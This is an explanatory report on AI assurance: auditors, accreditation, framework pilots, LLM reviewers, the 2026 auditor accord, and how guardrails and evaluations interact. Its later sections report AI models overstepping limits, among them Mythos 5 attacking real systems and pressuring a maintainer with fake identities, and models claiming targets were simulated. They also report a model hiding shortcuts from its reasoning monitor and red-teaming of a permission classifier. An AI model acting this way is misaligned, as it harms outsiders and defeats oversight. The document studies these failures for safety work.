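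Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests checking whether evidence is sound by asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what supports the step from the test to the claim. An outsider who repeated the energy supplier's 3,000 test conversations would get the same clean result and miss the accounts that staff had passed from one tenant to the next. Asking how the test accounts differ from real ones would be quicker and more likely to expose the problem.

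Evidence that frameworks make systems safer is scarce. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lack even suggestive evidence that they are usable or effective.

### Who does the checking

A company can have its own staff assess its system. They know it best and can start immediately, but they may have to tell their manager that the launch should wait. The energy supplier's head of customer service both owns the assistant and accepts its assurance case, so rejecting the case later would mean admitting her own mistake. An internal audit team that reports to the board would help. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 developers a score of zero on whether they involve internal auditors.

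A customer can also assess a company it buys from, as the energy supplier could assess the firm that provides its model. The customer has a good reason to look for faults, because it will have to deal with them later. But a small customer may get only a completed questionnaire, and a provider with a thousand customers cannot let each of them run its own inspection.

An independent body has no stake in the sale, and many customers can rely on one assessment. However, the company under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor. Independence also comes in degrees. Kim and colleagues define a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this definition would include an employee from another department.

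In safety engineering, the organisation that develops a system normally prepares its assurance case and reviews it first, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). A certification authority then reviews the case and accepts it if it finds no major flaws in the reasoning or weaknesses in the evidence.

Safety cases are hard for outsiders to review. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Outside reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers do, and may have to find the argument in the paperwork before they can criticise it. Yu and colleagues warn that these reviewers may check the presentation instead of the argument.

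### Accreditation and the regress

A certification body audits a company, such as an energy supplier, and certifies that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, assesses whether the certification body is competent and impartial enough to do this. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, supplements an older general standard for certification bodies by setting out what they need in order to audit AI management systems.

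Accreditation makes it less likely that an auditor will sign off a management system without understanding it. However, ISO/IEC 42006 concerns audits of how an organisation manages AI, and a correctly certified company can still have an AI system that fails. Accreditation is therefore much more useful for checking whether people followed the framework than whether the framework works.

Verifying the auditors also raises the objection that the chain of checks never ends. If a supplier needs an auditor and the auditor needs an accreditor, then someone has to check the accreditor too. Mature fields stop this regress in different places.

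At the last level of verification, national accreditation bodies evaluate one another under international agreements. They can all miss the same problems, but a body that accredits careless certifiers risks losing recognition abroad.

In company accounting, the chain of oversight ends with public authorities. In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the US Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The country's securities regulator supervises the board and is itself accountable to Congress and the courts.

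Measurement has the most satisfying way of verifying its own standards. An inspector tests a shop's scales with reference weights, a laboratory checks those weights against better ones, and the chain ends at the definition of the kilogram, which depends on a constant of nature. AI assurance has no such reference for "safe" or "fair", though it does for some narrow claims. For example, anyone can check a stated unit rate of 27.4p against the tariff document.

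Each extra layer of checking finds less than the one before. Suppose an auditor reviews 100 assurance cases a year, 20 of them have a serious flaw, and the auditor catches 80% of the flawed ones. The auditor therefore passes four flawed cases a year. If an equally skilled inspector rechecks one in ten of the cases the auditor passed, the inspector will find about one flawed case every three years.

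The inspector's repeat reviews can still be worth the money because they give the auditor a reason to be careful with every case, since any review might be repeated. If the auditor then catches 90% of flawed cases, only two a year get through instead of four. An inspector of inspectors would probably add little. The regress objection shows that certainty is impossible, but it is not a reason to do without the first two layers.

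### What a fair test would need

Companies that use a framework may have fewer failures than other companies even if the framework is useless, because careful companies are more likely to adopt one. Suppose half of all energy suppliers are careful and have unacceptable outputs in 0.5% of conversations, and the other half are careless and have them in 1.5%. If 80% of the careful suppliers and 20% of the careless ones adopt a framework that does nothing, its users will average 0.7% and everyone else 1.3%. Its publisher could then truthfully advertise that users have little more than half the failure rate of non-users.

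Kim and colleagues accept that a real test of effectiveness would be a randomised study lasting years. Researchers could draw lots to decide which willing suppliers adopt the framework this year and which adopt it later, then compare failures in the meantime. A rule of thumb gives the number of suppliers needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 16σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of failure rates between suppliers, and δ is the improvement the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting. If σ is 0.5 percentage points, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 16 suppliers in each group, and detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8% requires about 100 in each group. Few countries have 200 energy suppliers, so the researchers would have to recruit from other industries, where failures may not be comparable. Serious data disclosures might be too rare to compare.

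None of the published tests of AI assurance frameworks described below comes close to this design. They can still be useful, since a framework can improve safety only if people can apply it.

### The Carnegie Mellon pilots

Kim and colleagues, all of them at Carnegie Mellon University, built a framework for outside assessors with four components:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life
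- interview questions for each role, from leaders to the people the system affects
- a grid that grades both the process and its results from "lagging" to "industry-leading"
- a template for the final report

The overall grade also has four levels. The lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which is sensible because a company that withholds its records cannot claim that the assessors found nothing wrong.

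The researchers tried the framework on two real systems. The first, already retired, was a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The second, still in testing, was a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. They then gave six experts in assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views.

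The interviews did turn up serious problems. Leaders at the private firm had pushed for the tagging tool because the business wanted to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one employee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the public agency, an end user wanted information about the housing model's effects on people but had no way to get it.

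This shows that researchers can apply the framework and that it prompts staff to talk about real problems. But the staff already knew about the problems they described, and the researchers knew that the tagging tool had failed. A method that finds faults in a failed project might find just as many in a successful one. To estimate its false positive rate, the researchers would have to apply it to a mix of successful and failed systems without telling the assessors which were which.

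The framework is meant to assess results as well as process, but in the pilots the researchers collected no data on how either model performed. Interviews from the first pilot helped shape the grading grid, which the researchers then applied to the same system, so only the housing pilot tested the grid on a new system. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and make no causal claims. The accounting and consulting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the centre that funded part of the work.

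The experts mostly found the framework clear and comprehensive, but they judged it from only a ten-minute presentation. Three thought errors could arise, for instance because assessors differ in skill and judgment. Having two teams grade the same system separately would show how much the grade depends on who awards it.

The most discouraging comment came from a lawyer at a large car company, who could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. Even an excellent framework will mostly assess the systems that least need it if only confident companies volunteer.

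### Thirteen frameworks scored on paper

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) start from the worry that auditors cannot keep up with AI agents that may exist for only a few seconds. They compare this with cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists towards continuous monitoring of their controls. The state of those controls at any moment is called a company's "posture".

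One review screened 19,069 records and found 13 frameworks for auditing or assuring AI. It scored each from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. At level 1, the evidence consists of documents such as PDFs and signed statements. At level 4, called "posture-ready", the framework specifies continuous evidence and machine-executable checks. A high score in one area could not make up for a low one in another.

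None of the 13 reached level 4 in all three areas. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework scored fairly well on governance but 0 on audit, because it does not specify how to turn measurements into a verdict. Some technical proposals collected continuous records but gave no thresholds for deciding whether the results were acceptable.

That last finding is useful to anyone choosing a framework. The energy supplier, for example, could log every tool call and still have no rule for how many wrongful credits are acceptable.

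Lupo and colleagues then scored their own framework with the same method, and it reached level 4. This is weak evidence for the framework, because they wrote the scoring rules and designed the framework to fill the gaps they had found with those rules. The rules also assume that continuous automated assurance is better, so a framework that relied on a skilled reviewer spending two weeks with the system would score badly, even if such reviewers caught more faults.

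The comparison covers only what each framework specifies in writing, so it cannot show whether any of them, including the new one, prevents failures. In a worked example, Lupo and colleagues also applied one of Australia's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, which suggests that someone could use the framework in practice.

Their design reduces the evidence for each claim to a pass or a fail, so that software can combine the results for a whole organisation. They compare this with a supermarket bill, which turns many different items into one total. The comparison is not quite right, because failures of different severity can't be added up like prices. The energy supplier would want to know whether its one failed claim was about tariffs or about customers who cannot afford heating.

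### Language models as reviewers

When reviewing an assurance case takes months, a language model might do some of the work. Yu and colleagues asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to review four published assurance cases: two from the car industry, one for a pump that gives patients painkillers and one for messaging software. They used four criteria and three styles of instruction, and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

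The models found some real gaps. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that no evidence supported the claim that the pump guards against giving too much painkiller. But that case used the same label for two different claims, which led Gemini 2.0 Flash to report wrongly that the second also lacked evidence. All four models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist or missed real ones. They also flagged evidence as a problem when it was in outside documents they hadn't been given.

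The models' ratings agreed with one another hardly better than chance, with kappa values from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa tends to be low when the rated items are of similar quality, and most of the ratings here were close to 3 out of 5. The low values are therefore better evidence that the models' scores were uninformative than that the models disagreed sharply.

A bigger weakness is that the study had no set of correct answers. One researcher rated all 960 reviews after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague. The models were most useful for spotting errors of form. The best average usefulness score for criticising the argument itself, which matters most, was 2.7 on a scale from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful).

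Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed. That was reasonable for the models they tested, but newer models would probably do better. To measure how much better, researchers could plant known flaws in sound assurance cases, then count how many flaws each model finds and how many objections it raises to the sound parts. They could run the same test on human reviewers, whose miss rate the study did not measure.

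The energy supplier's case would be hard to check from documents alone, even if they were read perfectly. A good model might flag the possibility that accounts pass from one tenant to another, but it could not confirm this without access to the billing system.

### Evaluation tools that need assurance themselves

When a language model supplies the evidence for assurance, that model must also be verified. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies on putting responsible AI into practice. One of these found that a language-model judge could change its verdict when researchers rearranged the prompts and examples without changing their meaning. An unchanged AI system could therefore pass one evaluation and fail another.

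If a provider updates the model behind a judge, the error rates that a deployer uses to correct the judge's results may also become wrong without any visible sign. Nirujan and colleagues recommend recording the version of every automated judge, monitoring the judge and retesting it periodically.

The energy supplier could run its judge twice on each of 5,000 answers, changing the order of the examples the second time. If 6% of the verdicts changed, staff could read those 300 answers in about 15 hours. This would not catch answers that the judge gets wrong both times, so the supplier would still need experts to mark a sample. Better experts don't need to check their marks, as long as the question is as simple as whether a price matches a document.

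Human judgment is also an imperfect final check. Two of the review's researchers read 455 papers in full and separately decided which to include, using written criteria they had chosen themselves. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.28), and they had to settle the disagreements by discussion.

The review also found that many studies propose a design or build a prototype, but few follow one through long-term use. In one study of 85 open-source projects that used responsible-AI software, developers routinely logged technical measurements but rarely logged results on fairness or privacy. Even with a good framework, a later auditor would have little evidence on either.

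### The dispute over outside auditors in 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set a January date for board reviews.

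Oddly, the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors could use that month to learn how each company works, but any verdict they gave before the standards were issued would rest on criteria they or their client had chosen. The accord is also nonbinding, according to a Semafor passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment.

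Auditors are among the most vocal advocates of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the AI auditors. She favours accredited assessors, and her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that without rules, auditors who do the work properly will lose business to those who don't.

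Both firms would profit from such rules, but their argument is sound. If one auditor quotes for 2,000 hours of work and another for 200, and both can sell an "independent assessment", a company under pressure to launch has good reason to choose the cheaper one. Accreditation would help only if it tested the right skills. An auditor who is qualified to check a company's risk register may not know how to tell whether a model is behaving well because it has detected that it is being tested.

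The other main disagreement is about access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

Apollo Research, which carries out external evaluations, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using it internally. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

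Working inside the company would help evaluators judge whether the evidence is sound, but it could make them less independent. An evaluator who has a desk at the company and hopes to renew the contract has more to lose by reporting problems. US bank regulators also station examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for the regulator, and the bank cannot dismiss them.

Evaluators also need more than access, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An evaluator with every log the company keeps could still run the wrong test. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of safety testing and the evaluators' independence.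 These doubts call for different remedies, because paying evaluators from public funds would make them more independent but would not improve their tests.

Governments may require AI audits before the science matures. California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Mandatory audits would reach companies that never volunteer, but a law requiring only that an audit take place would also create a large market for the 200-hour version.

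The UK government took a more gradual approach in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025. It planned to bring together professional bodies and others to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI, which could later support professional certification. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Starting with individuals' skills makes sense while there are few agreed tests to accredit firms against. But the roadmap was a policy paper with no legal force, and it is unclear whether the present government stands by it.

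Neither the accord nor the roadmap would by itself show whether outside assessment makes AI safer. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines part of this question by analysing public evidence of how companies responded to evaluations. This evidence is probably incomplete, because a company may fix a fault without announcing it, or announce a fix it had already planned. Auditors hired under the accord could collect better evidence with little extra work by recording each fault they report, what the company changed and whether the fault came back.

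## Why guardrails, evaluations and assurance need one another

An auditor can report a fault, but the company has to fix it, and then someone has to test whether the fix worked. Guardrails, evaluations and assurance depend on one another in a similar way. The argument for this has three premises, each open to a serious objection:

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| A guardrail of unknown strength supports no claim | Engineers can verify a permission limit without sampling |
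| An evaluation stops nothing, and cannot cover every input unless guardrails narrow what can happen | A good enough model needs no guardrail |
| Neither persuades an outsider without an argument the outsider can check | Assurance adds paperwork |

Each objection is partly right, so the three activities do not depend on one another equally in every case.

### A guardrail of unknown strength

Suppose the energy supplier tells its regulator that a filter screens every answer for other customers' data. If the assistant would otherwise disclose data 40 times a month, a filter that misses 5% of disclosures lets two through, and one that misses 95% lets 38 through. The statement is true of both filters, so the regulator learns almost nothing about how many customers are affected.

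The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is an example of developers measuring a guardrail's strength, improving the guardrail and measuring again. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private.

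Apollo retested the classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

A developer who retried only the attacks the old classifier missed would overlook the 2%. At these rates, if the old classifier missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 that the old one had caught. Testing on unseen attacks also makes it unlikely that Anthropic had merely taught the classifier to recognise the examples Apollo had shared.

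Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to real traffic, because the attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because some file edits never reach the classifier. A better classifier would not catch those edits. Anyone reporting a guardrail's strength therefore has to specify which cases the claim covers, including those that bypass the guardrail.

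It also has to specify what counts as a miss. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) asks whether a classifier should step in when an agent makes a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. An evaluator who expects the classifier to block the change itself would record more misses than one who expects a block only at the later step. Apollo, which also sells an oversight tool for AI agents, expects to repeat such tests when developers release new classifiers or when the models become riskier.

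The first premise should not require a statistical estimate for every guardrail, because the strength of some guardrails can be established in other ways. An engineer can verify the £50 credit limit by reading its code and trying one request on each side of the limit, and a sample of 3,000 conversations would add little.

A fixed limit needs far less testing than a classifier, but someone still has to check that it works in the running system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Trying to load one outside web page from each test environment would probably have revealed the mistake.

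### What an evaluation cannot stop

If the energy supplier's assistant started granting £50 to everyone who asked, an evaluation could detect the problem but not stop the payments, which could reach £10 million in a month.

Suppose the supplier adds a daily limit of £20,000. The software totals the day's credits and refuses any that would take the total over the limit. The most the supplier can lose in a 30-day month is then

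30 × £20,000 = £600,000

whatever the model does. The hourly cut-off of £2,000 would not achieve this on its own, because credits that stayed just below it could still reach almost £48,000 a day.

A small number of tests can offer the same protection, but only while customers behave like the testers. A loss of £600,000 would take 12,000 wrongful credits of £50, or 6% of the month's conversations. By the rule of three, 50 tests with no failures are enough to put a 95% upper bound of 6% on the failure rate. But if someone discovers a phrase that always produces a credit and posts it online, thousands of people could use it the next day. The earlier tests would be no help then, though the daily limit would still hold.

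The limit also reduces what the testers have to cover. They do not need to try hundreds of ways of asking for £5,000, because the credit tool would reject them all. They can spend that time on errors the limit does not prevent, such as giving a £30 credit to a customer the supplier never overcharged, or refusing credit to one it did overcharge.

A daily limit can delay refunds to honest customers. If the supplier double-charged 1,000 people £30 each and they all complained on the same day, the software would pay about 666 of them and make the rest wait. The supplier could let the head of customer service raise the limit on such days, but the £600,000 ceiling would then depend on her judgment as well as on the software.

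### An evaluation that needed guardrails

An evaluation can cause harm if nothing limits the system under test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

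The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. The evaluation produced valuable evidence about the model, but the maintainer and the security team prevented or limited the harm. The institute acknowledges that it had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation.

About 8% of runs included unsanctioned actions, but this share is a poor guide to how often a released product would take them, because the conditions were unusual. Customers cannot buy the models in that configuration, and nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope, although in other runs the agent misbehaved even with correct instructions.

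The incident is much better evidence about how to run evaluations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The institute had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests, and was able to resume most of the work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

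The missing safeguards might have made a large difference. In the separate incidents at Anthropic, the company said the guardrails it had disabled for testing would have blocked the behaviour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That claim about the guardrails' strength needs its own evidence. One way to test it would be to run the recorded actions through the guardrails and count how many they block.

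### Whether a good enough model needs guardrails

If a model almost never produced an unacceptable output, a guardrail could do more harm than good. Suppose the energy supplier's model improved until only one conversation in a million was bad. The supplier would have one bad conversation about every five months, but its filter, with a 2% false positive rate, would still wrongly block about 4,000 good ones every month. Unless a single bad conversation would be catastrophic, the supplier should probably remove the filter.

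The £50 limit is different. The written rule never allows a larger credit, so the limit blocks nobody who is entitled to one, and it makes sense to keep it even with an excellent model. The objection applies mainly to guardrails that often block good outputs.

The supplier would also have to verify that the model was that good. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Checking the results at three minutes each would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work.

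A newer model is not always safer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which another language model simulated the whole environment, so nothing could reach the real world. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's test, however, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target.

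The two results are compatible because the tests used different scenarios. But a deployer who saw only OpenAI's result might have concluded that the problem had gone away and removed a guardrail that was still needed.

A model's ability to recognise harm is not enough either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. An evaluation that only asked the model whether an action was harmful could therefore have given it a good score. In UK AISI's tests, newer Claude models attacked less, which gives the objection some support, but they also said more often that they were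 being tested.

### An argument that outsiders can check

Suppose the energy supplier sends its regulator the code for the daily limit and the results of 3,000 tests. The regulator cannot tell whether the tests were run on the version customers now use, or whether another program can issue credits without being checked against the limit. The supplier's engineers may know the answers, but the regulator needs to see how the evidence fits together and where it could be wrong.

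A safety case, as UK AISI uses the term, covers a system only in one specific setting. A safety case that relied on the cyber safeguards in a model's released version would not have covered the July tests, in which the testers had switched off those safeguards.

The institute had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models became more capable. A written assurance case could have stated the assumption that the models would not use their access against outsiders, and required staff to reconsider it before testing a much more capable model. Staff might still have reached the wrong conclusion.

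People who object that assurance adds paperwork are often right. The energy supplier had a change request, a risk assessment and a signature, but its assistant still gave a woman's new address to her former husband. The supplier would lose little by skipping any document that could not lead someone to delay a launch, change the system or withdraw a claim.

However, preparing evidence for an outsider can reveal faults. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three of its four incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, staff found the fourth, from January 2026, in a set that the scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

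This is only one case, and a more thorough internal search might have found the fourth incident without METR. Still, a company has a reason to check whether its records are complete if outsiders will read them. Anthropic's agreement with METR makes that check more useful because it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and, according to Anthropic, lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. With only the transcripts in which Anthropic had already found a problem, METR could explain those incidents but could not tell whether there were more. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, a short time to examine so many records.

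### When two protections miss the same cases

A deployer that has guardrails, evaluations and an assurance case can still be badly mistaken if all three rely on the same faulty assumption. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when two protections fail on the same case for the same reason.

The chance that two checks both miss a bad case is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

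If the checks err independently, the last term is the second check's ordinary miss rate. In that case, if each check misses 10%, both miss the same 1%, or 20 of the energy supplier's 2,000 bad conversations a month.

Now suppose half of each check's 200 misses are wrong prices from the same mislabelled tariff file. Both checks compare answers against that file, so both miss the same 100 conversations. If their other errors are independent, they will also both miss about five of the remaining 1,900, for a total of about 105 instead of 20. Each check on its own still has a miss rate of 10%, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

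Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers provides real figures. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused their usual 13.6% of those 116, or about 16:

| | Commands the classifier blocked | Commands the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 937 | 116 |
| Testers' refusals expected if errors were independent | 127 | 16 |
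| Testers' actual refusals | 137 | 6 |

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the errors were independent, the number of refusals among the 116 would have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so six is nearly three standard deviations below the expected number. Together, the testers and the classifier missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. The difference was small only because the testers caught so few commands overall.

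The overlap is more likely due to commands that looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier than to tired testers, since the classifier did no worse in long sessions. The table cannot confirm this, because it shows which commands both missed but not why.

Common-mode failure is a particular risk when one model checks another of the same kind. The York researchers who criticised the guardrail metaphor warn about a model guarding itself. If a model misreads "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history, a second copy may well misread it the same way. Claude Code's classifier is a Claude model, so hiding the agent's prose from the classifier does not prevent both from making the same mistake.

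A guard model from a different developer might help, though perhaps less than hoped. Järviniemi and colleagues found problems similar to those of Mythos 5 in models from other providers, and they warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. If several models tend to accept the same poor reason for believing that a target is simulated, changing the supplier of the guard will not solve the problem. A fixed limit on network access is a better complement to a model because it does not depend on reasoning about the target.

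The energy supplier could measure the overlap between its own checks by running both on the same bad conversations and counting how many both miss, but it would need a large enough sample. If two independent checks each miss 10% of 100 bad conversations, the expected overlap is only one conversation, and a result of two or three would be hard to interpret.

### One signal for control and measurement

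When the same signal is used both to control a system and to measure it, the system may adapt to the control in a way that improves the measurement but not the behaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured the problem by reading the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the remaining shortcuts had become harder to find.

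This happened in training, not in a production guardrail. A filter that blocks an answer does not change the model's parameters, so it would not by itself teach the model to hide anything. The case shows what can happen when developers train a model against the signal they also use to detect its misconduct. A LessWrong post, *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, repeats the rule that developers should never train on such a signal.

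Developers can break the rule by accident. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed about 8% of the model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, to the reward function, which scores the model's behaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. An earlier error had affected far fewer training episodes for one of them.

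Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, argues that this significantly reduces confidence in what the model's reasoning reveals. Anthropic's disclosure does not establish that the model learned to hide anything. But a developer whose assurance case relies on reading the model's reasoning now has to explain why the exposure did not matter, and it cannot do that without a record of what its training rewarded.

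A deployer can create the same problem without training a model. Suppose the energy supplier judges its assistant by how many answers its filter blocks, and asks its engineers to reduce that number. They reword the system prompt until the number falls from 5,760 a month to 3,000. The assistant may be making fewer mistakes, or it may be wording the same mistakes in ways the filter does not recognise. To find out, the supplier needs staff to check a random sample of delivered answers, and the engineers should not use that sample to adjust the prompt.
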